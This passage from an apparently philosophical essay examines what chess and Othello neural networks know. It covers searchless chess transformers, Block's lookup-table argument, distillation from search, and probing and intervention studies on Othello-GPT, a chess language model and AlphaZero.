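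Sutton contrasts knowledge that people build in with methods that use computation. The record doesn't support a broader contrast between knowledge and computation. Stockfish's network was produced by computation, and it does the job of the old handwritten chess knowledge more accurately. If the old formula expressed knowledge about king safety and pawn structure, there is little reason to say that the program became less knowledgeable when the network replaced it. But people can no longer read the knowledge directly from the program, so researchers have to find out by experiment what the network has learned.

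## How well does a learned predictor play when it may not search?

Stockfish's network never plays a game by itself, so match results show only how well it plays with search. Researchers can find out how much chess a network has learned by removing the search and letting the network choose the moves.

### The searchless chess experiment

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind downloaded 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and extracted about 530 million distinct positions. They then used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

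Each label is Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and Ruoss and colleagues converted *c* centipawns with the formula

win percentage = 100 / (1 + *e*^(−0.00368*c*))

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" converts a chess engine's evaluations into chances of winning, so a lead of one pawn becomes 59% and a lead of nine pawns becomes 96%. The paper divides this scale into 128 equal bins and trains transformers with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million weights to predict the right bin for a position and a move.

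Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks on the two other targets, scoring a position without a move and naming Stockfish's best move. When all three networks learned from the same million games, the one that scored moves was 235 Elo points above the one that scored positions and 492 above the one that named the best move. But each position supplies about 30 labelled moves and only one label of either other kind. With 40 million examples each, the two scoring networks played equally well, and both were still about 250 points ahead of the third. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the name of the best move carries too little information. The label is the same whether the second-best move is nearly as good or loses a queen.

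Each pair of systems played 400 games in the main tournament. The last column gives the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles in which the system found every move of the solution.

| System | Search during play | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (source of the labels) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
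| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Transformer, 136 million weights | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |

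Search adds 566 Elo points to Leela's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's. Leela with 400 simulations should therefore score an average of 0.96 per game against its own policy network, by the Elo formula. The largest transformer trails the version of Stockfish that labelled its data by 412 points, so Stockfish should score an average of 0.91 per game against it. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn a good but imperfect approximation of Stockfish's search, and they don't know whether a larger network would close the gap.

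Leela's value network without tree search is rated only 52 Elo points below AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a good enough network can nearly make up for the search a weaker one needs.

The largest transformer also had some help when it played people and other programs. Its input describes the current position but not the earlier moves, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, and a handwritten check does this instead. The labels also give every forced checkmate 100%, however many moves it takes. In a won position, many moves may therefore score almost the same, and the network can keep switching between winning plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, when the network's top five moves all scored above 99%, the program consulted Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation agreed, played the one Stockfish ranked highest. The player therefore used some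 search, but only when the game was nearly won.

### Why 2895 and 2299 are not comparable

The largest transformer has a third rating, 2895, from blitz games against people on Lichess, in which each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. The same network was rated 2299 against other programs on Lichess. These two ratings can't be compared directly. If they were on the same scale, the network would be expected to average 0.97 points per game against itself, instead of 0.5.

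People on Lichess rarely play programs, so few games connect the ratings of the two groups. Ruoss and colleagues suggest two further reasons why the network's rating is higher against people than against programs. People tend to resign lost positions, whereas programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably. Strong human players who studied its games found that most of its losses to programs were each due to a single blunder.

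Ruoss and colleagues fixed the tournament scale by setting this network's rating to 2299, its Lichess rating against programs, so the tournament rating is not independent evidence of the network's strength.

They describe 2895 as grandmaster level. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) don't use that term for any network of this type. They point out that online ratings run well above ordinary tournament ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls, which give people time to calculate properly. The only games against people they found outside Lichess were in a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela policy network won it 5–0 against a player rated above 2100. This is a good result, but 2100 is far below grandmaster level.

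### Scoring every legal move is close to a one-ply search

The largest transformer's program scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, which is nearly a one-ply minimax search. The only difference is that it doesn't make the move on a board before scoring it, so the network has to account for the move's effect. Networks that scored moves and networks that scored positions showed no measurable difference in strength when they had equal amounts of data.

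Miłosz and colleagues therefore call the method a one-ply value lookup. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) say in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that such a program emulates a depth-one search. A policy network is the stricter test because it runs once and outputs a move.

Policy networks have improved since the DeepMind experiment. Monroe and Chalmers trained a transformer with 243 million weights on games that Leela had played against itself. Its policy output alone reached 2347, on a scale that puts Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2299, and used about a thirtieth of the computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, reached 2374 with a network of 191 million weights. Both networks can also play by scoring the position after every legal move:

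| Network | Policy alone | Value of every legal move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, in Ruoss and colleagues | 1777 | 1992 | 215 |
| Leela, in Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 126 |
| Monroe and Chalmers | 2347 | 2385 | 38 |
| Monroe and colleagues | 2374 | 2466 | 92 |

The extra ply helps every time, but we can't attribute the whole difference to it, because the policy and value outputs also learn from different targets. The newest policy network doesn't use the extra ply, yet it is rated above the DeepMind transformer, which does. So strong play doesn't depend on comparing legal moves. The margins of error in the last row are about 37 points each way, and ratings from different tournaments don't match exactly. For example, Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's policy network at 1620, a figure taken from Ruoss and colleagues, whose table now lists 1777.

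Part of the improvement came from knowledge that people built into the model. The DeepMind transformer reads the board as a line of text and has to learn from its training data how the squares are related, for example that a bishop can cross between opposite corners in one move. Monroe and colleagues designed a component for chess that adjusts the connections between squares based on the position. Small networks with this component were rated 83 Elo points higher than those with a simpler encoding.

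Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the 2374 network further by letting it play against itself without search and rewarding it for results. Their best version gained about 17 points and scored 52% in 1,000 games against the original. They warn that even this gain may be an overestimate, because they picked the best of many versions.

They also trained a version on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9% for the original, but its rating was about 260 Elo points lower. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. A likely reason is that every puzzle contains a winning tactic and most positions in a game do not, the same limitation that made PARADISE look stronger than it was. In a milder case from the DeepMind tournament, Leela's policy network and the smallest transformer solved almost the same share of puzzles, but their ratings were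 267 points apart. Anyone who calls a network reliable at chess therefore has to specify which part of chess they mean.

### Block's lookup table

A strong rating doesn't show how a network finds its moves. The simplest possibility is that it has memorized them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) gave the classic argument that a system could perform perfectly from memory and have no intelligence.

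Block argued against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person types. He noted that only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour. He imagined a large team of programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what one particular person would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine searches this stored list for a conversation that begins with everything said so far, and prints the next line. It would pass any one-hour test, but Block said it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

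One objection is that the same argument would deny intelligence to every machine that people program. Block replied that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whoever built it. But when his lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that exact pun. He compared the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so that his brilliant moves are no evidence that he can play.

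*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If a similar argument works for chess, researchers could identify a lookup table by testing it on enough different tasks, without examining its internal workings. Millière and Buckner are less hopeful about behavioural tests of language models, because two systems can give the same answers by different mechanisms.

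### Does a tablebase know endings?

Nobody could build Block's machine, but a tablebase is a real machine of that kind for a small domain. Block's objection that the intelligence is borrowed doesn't quite apply to a tablebase, because a program computed the entries and nobody thought of them. He also thought his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, such as the use of general principles. This objection applies better, because a table has even less of that richness than a search program.

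Block was writing about intelligence, though, and knowledge may require less. A tablebase is perfectly reliable. It is also correct in nearby cases, such as when we move the kings or change whose turn it is. A reliabilist, or someone who thinks knowledge requires safety, could object to saying that a tablebase has knowledge only because a table has no beliefs.

The tablebase does much worse on transfer. It contains the right result for the king-and-pawn ending with a pair of rooks added, but as a separate entry. If someone deleted all the entries without rooks, those with rooks would not change, whereas a player who forgot how the pawn ending works would no longer know when to trade the rooks. It seems reasonable to say that a tablebase contains knowledge about endings, as an encyclopedia does about history, but not that it knows them.

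### Could the network have memorised its answers?

*Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that a tester can expose a lookup table by using inputs that are new to the system. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12.

Ruoss and colleagues tested their networks on games from a different month. The training data contained 14.7% of the positions in those games, mostly from the first few moves, which players often repeat. Ruoss and colleagues left these positions in so that the test would resemble ordinary chess. The training data also contained the starting positions of 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzles.

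The puzzle overlap could have raised the largest network's score by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The network solved about 9,540 of the 10,000 puzzles, or 95.4%. If it solved all 133 overlapping puzzles from memory, it still solved about 9,407 of the other 9,867, or 95.3%. The overlap in game positions is large enough to raise scores on that test noticeably, so a separate score for the other 85.3% of positions would be better evidence.

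The network is also too small to hold a complete copy of its training labels. If each weight takes four bytes, its 270 million weights take about 1.1 gigabytes. The 15.3 billion labels, at seven bits each, would take about 13 gigabytes, even without a record of which position each belongs to. The network could still have memorised a small part of the data exactly.

These figures rule out exact recall as the main explanation of the network's strength, but the network could still be relying on similarities to positions it saw in training. A position counts as new even if it differs from a training position only by one pawn moved one square, with no effect on the best move. A puzzle may also be new even though its tactic, such as a knight attacking the king and queen at once, occurs in thousands of training positions.

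Some critics have suggested that language models work as "fuzzy hash tables" that group similar inputs and give them similar outputs. *Representation in large language models* argues that such a system must still represent the features it uses to group inputs, so the suggestion is one account of how representation works, not an alternative to representation.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't establish which features the network uses. The two versions of the king-and-pawn ending differ only in whose turn it is. A network that grouped positions by how similar the boards look would give both the same evaluation and get one wrong. If it instead grouped them by who has the opposition, it would get both right, and we would have little reason to call that mere memory. We can't tell from the overlap figures which kind of grouping the network has learned.

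One result suggests that learned predictors play better from familiar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces before the game, the smallest transformer's rating against programs fell from 2054 to 1539.

### Compiled search

Even if the network didn't copy its answers, it learned from answers that search had produced. Every label in the DeepMind experiment came from a Stockfish search. Leela's policy network, like AlphaZero's, learns to match how often its own tree search visits each move. If 450 of 600 simulations go through a king move, for example, training pushes the network to give that move a probability of about 0.75. Training a network to reproduce another system's outputs is called distillation, and Monroe and colleagues describe Leela's training as the repeated distillation of a search-assisted network back into the network itself. When they varied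 the type of network that produced the training games, the new networks were almost equally strong. They concluded that the strength of the searching player matters far more than the network inside it.

There is a good case for calling these networks compiled search. A compiler translates a program once so that it runs faster afterwards, and distillation similarly does years of computation in advance so that the network can answer in milliseconds. A tablebase is the extreme case, because it stores answers that were all computed in advance. On this view, the network's good moves are evidence of Stockfish's ability, just as the moves that Block's man relays between two grandmasters are evidence of the grandmasters' ability. Self-play without search could strengthen a network without relying on a searching teacher, but it added very little in Miłosz and colleagues' experiment.

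But Block's man needs a grandmaster's reply to the position in front of him, while the network chooses its moves without Stockfish, apart from the help in won positions, and plays well in positions Stockfish never labelled. Block himself didn't think a skill has to be self-taught. He said our intelligence is no less ours if our parents' efforts mainly produced it. Many chess players now learn openings from engines, and we still count them as knowing those openings even though a search found the moves. Sosa's account leads to the same conclusion, since its test is whether an answer is correct because of the system's competence, not where that competence came from.

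The comparison with a compiler is also inexact, because a compiled program gives the same outputs as the original, while the network's outputs differ from Stockfish's. The network also can't be repeating Stockfish's search step by step, because it passes each position through only 16 layers. It may look ahead to some extent within those layers, but with much less computation. The strong players who reviewed its games for Ruoss and colleagues thought its style differed from Stockfish's. It sacrificed pieces for long-term attacks, and Stockfish evaluated some of those sacrifices as mistakes. In one game, it played a rook sacrifice that it evaluated differently from Stockfish, and on the next move its evaluation changed to match Stockfish's.

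A network trained on one engine's search can also judge a position correctly in a single evaluation when another engine's very large search gets it wrong. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break down. Their network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored Leela's opponent as about seven pawns ahead. Its score stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to show their network's strengths, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

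Knowing where a skill came from still helps predict its errors. A network trained on Stockfish's scores would probably learn to misjudge that fortress too, because the labels for such positions would be wrong. The largest DeepMind transformer has trouble finishing won games for a similar reason. Its labels didn't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five, so its aimless play in those games is poor evidence that it can't recognise a win.

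## Do trained networks represent the game they play?

Two of the six conditions, representation and causal use, require evidence from inside the network, because its playing strength and the source of its training labels don't show what it computes when it chooses a move. Researchers test representation with probes and causal use with interventions. Some of the clearest results come from networks that learned a game from lists of moves, without ever being shown the board.

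### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network keeps track of what is on the square d4. They run the trained network on many games and record the activations of one layer, which may be a list of 512 numbers for each position. They know from the game records what was on d4 in each position. Without changing the network, they train a probe to predict the contents of d4 from the activations, then test the probe on new games.

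The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible content of the square and picks the content with the largest sum. The probe's output is softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the list of activations, *W* holds the probe's weights, and softmax converts the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer between the activations and the output, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

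A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. A list of moves determines the board, so the input already contains all the information. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* compares this to an image with scrambled pixels, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. A sufficiently powerful probe could itself reconstruct the board by replaying the game from traces of the moves. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple and train them on a copy of the network with random weights as well. If a probe does much better on the trained network, training has put the information into a form that is easier to read.

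Even if a probe can decode the board from a network's activations, the network may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, then check whether the network's output fits the new board.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the middle. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but because a disc can change colour many times, a reader has to replay the game to find out what colour each disc is.

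In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. The network receives each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicates that the game has a board, which squares are neighbours, or that discs change colour. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 games between people.

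On new games, the version trained on random games gave an illegal move the highest probability 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

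They then trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. The table gives each probe's error rate in the layer where it did best:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one, while the nonlinear probe did far better. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

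### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. They trained new linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while the linear probes they trained to classify discs as black or white never exceeded 75%.

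A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign. Suppose the network represents *m* and *t*, and a linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with black discs require

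*a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0

and adding these gives *c* > 0. The two cases with white discs require

*a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0

which gives *c* < 0. No choice of weights meets all four requirements, so a linear probe can't recover colour from *m* and *t*, although a nonlinear probe can.

The probe can still identify empty squares. If it does no better than chance on the colour of each disc, and discs occupy about 47% of squares, it will be wrong on about 23.5% of squares. Both teams' linear probes for colour had error rates close to this, between 20% and 25%.

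Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides in turn, and the same rule applies to each, so it needs to represent only which discs belong to the player about to move. People watching a game think of the discs as black and white. A probe may therefore fail because the researchers chose a description that suits people better than the network.

### Changing the board inside the network

Both teams tested whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified one chosen disc as the opposite colour. They had to repeat this in every layer from the fourth onwards. If they changed only one layer, the next could restore the original disc because it also used unaltered information.

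Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method. For each square, their linear probe gives a direction *p* in activation space for each of the states "mine", "yours" and "empty". They added α*p* to the activations *x*, where α sets the size of the change. Adding the "mine" direction for a square that holds an opponent's disc makes the network predict moves as if the disc were the player's own, and adding the "empty" direction makes it predict moves as if the disc were not there.

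If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers took the network's eight most likely moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. The baseline in the table compares the network's original predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

| Change to the board | Method | Baseline errors | Errors after the intervention |
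|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a board that can occur in a game | Small steps | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, giving a board that cannot occur | Small steps | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is particularly good evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to those boards. The network can't have learned what to do in them from its training games, so it has to apply what it learned about legal moves to a new arrangement of discs.

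From about halfway through the game, however, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves before it has the whole board correct. Nanda and colleagues found this by comparing the first layer at which each was correct. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may need only rough information about the squares around each one. It still uses the board at that stage, since altering the board changed its predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average against a baseline of 1.988.

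### Information that a network doesn't use

Probes can read the board from a small Othello network even when interventions don't show that the network uses it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained networks with one to eight layers, and even the smallest predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from the one-layer network. It was about as accurate there as on the first layer of the eight-layer network, where it was right about 91% of the time. But when they changed the one-layer network's representation of the board, its predictions didn't change to match. A four-layer network did use its representation of the board.

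They found the same mismatch inside the eight-layer network. Its last two layers had some of the highest probe accuracies, at 99.5%, but changing the board representation there did not affect the next move. Interventions worked best in the middle layers and early in the game.

These failures may partly reflect where the researchers made the changes. In a one-layer network, the only step after that layer is to convert the activations into move probabilities, so information about the board can't affect the choice unless it is already encoded as a preference for certain moves. The last layers of the larger network may similarly represent the board after the network has finished using it. A failed intervention therefore shows that the network doesn't use the information after that point, but the network may have used it earlier.

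### A chess network that reads game records

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) writes that Nanda and colleagues had poor results with the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games rather than random ones. Karvonen suspected that it had seen too few games. He trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, written in ordinary notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks learned to predict the next character of this text.

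The larger network, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. He also checked 100 of its games for copying, and by the tenth turn none of them matched any game in the training data.

A linear probe then classified each square as empty or as holding one of the six kinds of piece from either side, which makes 13 possibilities. It was right 99.6% of the time for the trained network and 74.7% for the same network with random weights. The second figure is high because many squares are easy to guess, so the result for the trained network should be judged against that baseline.

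To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Without the subtraction, 40.5% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the network still moved it. After the subtraction, 92% were legal.

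The network could have achieved some of this improvement just by avoiding moves with the missing piece, without changing anything else it computed about the board. But 92% of its new moves were legal on the modified board and only 85.4% were legal on the original. So at least 6.6% were legal only because the piece was gone, as when another piece might move to the empty square. The network therefore treated at least some of the emptied squares as available. The intervention was imprecise, though. When Karvonen removed a pawn on c2, the probe also became less certain about the other pawns.

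Karvonen's network also represents something that isn't on the board. A linear probe could tell whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network. This information helps to predict the next move, because weak and strong players choose differently. Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding the resulting "skill vector" to the activations, or subtracting it, changed how well the network played:

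| Games against the weakest Stockfish | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% won | 72.3% won | 11.9% won |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% won | 43.2% won | 5.9% won |

In the second row, the network probably predicts more weak moves because a game that starts with 20 random moves looks like one between very weak players. The vector counteracts this. The weights are the same with and without the vector, so the network had learned more about chess than its usual play in those games showed. When a network is trained to predict people's moves, including their mistakes, a test of playing strength can therefore underestimate what the network has learned.

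### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello training with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. All seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time after training on the full set of random games. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than the same models starting from random weights, particularly with little training data, so their skill at Othello did not come from knowledge of language.

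Yuan and Søgaard worried that a probe might succeed because of accidental correlations, so they instead compared the models with each other by looking for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The mapped activations were similar, with scores from 69% to 97% depending on the models, the data and the method. They regard this as more solid evidence that language models learn the Othello board than the earlier studies provided.

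Similarity between models' activations seems to be weaker evidence than the interventions. Two models could have similar activations because they read the same moves in the same order, even if neither represents who owns each disc. Yuan and Søgaard also made these comparisons with models trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, those models still predicted an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time. Similar activations in models that make so many mistakes can't show that the models have learned the board accurately. The study does show that learning to make legal moves doesn't depend on one particular type of network.

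### Many local rules

None of these studies explains how Othello-GPT works out who owns each disc. It can't update the board one move at a time for a whole game, as a person would, because each move would need a separate layer. A game can have up to 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. It has to compute the board in a few steps, working on many moves at once.

It seems to do much of this with rules about particular squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule that earlier researchers had found in a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a layer. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, because a disc on A4 may have trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But if D4 is empty, the move traps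 nothing in that row. Other parts of the network must then correct the result, since the final board is almost always accurate.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, such as whether E2 is empty. In layer 5 (counting from zero), these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a certain move legal, such as a diagonal row of the opponent's discs that ends with one of the player's own.

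To test whether the network uses these neurons, the researchers switched off the ones associated with one pattern. They compared positions where that pattern made a certain move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The tenfold difference shows that the neurons do roughly what their trees describe. But the probability stayed above that level in more than 90% of the first group, so the network must have other ways of detecting that the move is legal.

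### Is a collection of rules a world model?

A world model represents the state of a domain and how that state changes. Othello-GPT clearly represents the state, because probes can read the board from the network's activations, and changing the represented board changes the predicted moves. It is harder to say whether the network represents how the board changes. The actual rule for flipping discs fits in one sentence and applies everywhere on the board, whereas the network's rule about A4 applies to one row, and it needs other neurons for the same situation elsewhere. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, there is a good case that the network has state-of-the-world understanding, but a weaker case that it has principled understanding.

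Repeating a rule for different squares doesn't by itself show that the network lacks the rules of Othello. A programmer who wants a fast Othello program might write out every line through every square in advance, and we wouldn't say that the program lacked the rules. An eight-layer network that has to check all the squares at once may have no way to do it with less computation. It would also be odd to require a single compact rule if the separate rules always gave the same results as it would.

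The more serious worry is that the table and the rules don't always give the same results. The programmer's table would be exact, while the rule about A4 is right only in most games and depends on other rules to correct it. A system of such rules can be almost perfect on typical games and still fail when an unusual combination of moves triggers several rules that are wrong in the same way. The interventions with impossible boards don't rule this out, because they test how the network uses a board it already has, not how it computes the board from the moves. Behavioural tests for world models check for such failures directly.

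Othello-GPT therefore seems to have an accurate model of the board and a patchwork of mostly reliable rules for updating it. Whether these together count as a world model depends on how general a world model must be. The results do show that the network does more than match surface patterns in lists of moves, because such patterns alone would not give it a representation of the board that researchers can edit.

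### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network receives the location of every piece as input, so the interesting question is whether it also represents concepts that people use to judge positions, such as king safety or a threat to the queen. AlphaZero trained without human games, so it could not have copied these concepts from people.

For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers at DeepMind and Google worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Some came from the handwritten evaluation of Stockfish 8, which has separate terms for material, mobility, threats and king safety. The researchers wrote 116 more, for features such as pins and forks.

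They calculated these numbers for positions from human games and trained linear probes to predict them from AlphaZero's activations. Each of the network's 20 layers has 16,384 activations, so a probe could easily fit accidental patterns. To prevent this, they penalised large probe weights in a way that pushed most of them to zero. They trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at many points in the network's million training steps, so they could see when the network acquired a concept and in which layers.

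They used two controls to interpret the results. They trained probes on the network's input to see which concepts were easy to read before the network had computed anything. They also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept. If these probes had succeeded, it would have meant that probes could extract anything from so many activations.

For concepts with many possible values, the score is *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. Probes for Stockfish's total evaluation scored very low early in training, began to improve after about 16,000 steps, and levelled off around 128,000. By 64,000 steps they scored above 0.75 from the tenth layer on. Many other concepts began to emerge around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of openings was also changing quickly. Development was much the same in a second training run.

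AlphaZero's evaluation also changed during training. When the researchers predicted its value output from human concepts, material mattered most early on, and king safety and mobility became important only later. Human beginners often learn in a similar order, though the researchers also found clear differences between AlphaZero's development and the history of human chess.

A probe's accuracy at detecting whether the opponent threatens checkmate rose throughout the network, which suggests a small amount of look-ahead. For threats in general, accuracy peaked in the early layers of the trained network and then fell sharply. The early layers may compute threats as an intermediate result that later layers use and then discard. Such an intermediate result would resemble the premises that Cummins required for knowledge. However, accuracy would also fall if later layers stored the threats in a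 nonlinear form.

The researchers also examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't account for the coming capture because Stockfish's search plays out captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search doesn't do this in the same way, so it is more useful for its network to account for the capture. The probe's predictions were apparently too high because the network's activations reflected theScapture, which Stockfish's score left out.

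Probes did badly on several concepts involving pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. The network may lack these concepts, or it may spread them over too many activations for a probe with few nonzero weights to find.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers did not intervene on the concepts. They acknowledge that their probes measure only correlation. A probe for king safety might be detecting something that usually goes with it, such as the number of attacking pieces left on the board. Interventions are also harder in chess than in Othello. Flipping one disc gives a new board with a known set of legal moves, but nobody can make a king less safe without changing many other things, and there is no exact answer for how much the evaluation should then drop. The study therefore provides good evidence that AlphaZero represents these concepts,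 but the evidence that the representations affect its output is much weaker than for Othello-GPT.

### Concepts in Hex and Stockfish

Behavioural tests can fill part of this gap. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), Charles Lovering, Jessica Forde and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style system that plays Hex. A basic concept in Hex is the bridge, two stones of the same colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent plays in one of these cells, the owner can connect the stones by playing in the other, so players can treat a bridge as already connected.

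Lovering and colleagues used probes to test whether the network encodes such concepts, and behavioural tests to check whether the system plays as if it had them. When an opponent plays in one of a bridge's two cells, a system that understands bridges should play in the other. This response would show that an encoded concept has a counterpart in the system's play, but it wouldn't prove that the system uses the representation the probe found, which an intervention might.

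Lovering and colleagues found that the tree search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them, as we would expect, since the network learns from the search. Early in training, the full system could therefore play as if it had a concept that its network did not yet represent. They also found that the final layers best encoded concepts for short-term play near the end of the game, while the middle layers best encoded concepts for longer-term play.

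For several years, Stockfish contained both a neural network and the handwritten evaluation that the network was replacing. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (IJCAI 2023), Aðalsteinn Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson used probes to look for chess concepts in the network. They also compared the network's scores with the handwritten evaluation's scores for the same positions to identify and explain the main differences.

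Finding concepts from the old formula in Stockfish's network would be less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero. Stockfish's first networks learned from scores based on that formula, so people's ideas about king safety and pawns had already shaped the training data. The positions where the network and the formula disagree are more interesting, because the network plays better. It may have learned something there that the programmers left out, though it may also be wrong about some of those positions.

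### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All these probes look for concepts that people already have, but Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for ones that people don't have. In a given position, AlphaZero's search selects one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for a direction in the network's activations along which the selected lines consistently scored higher than the rejected ones. Such a direction might correspond to a concept that guides AlphaZero's choices, even if nobody has a name for it.

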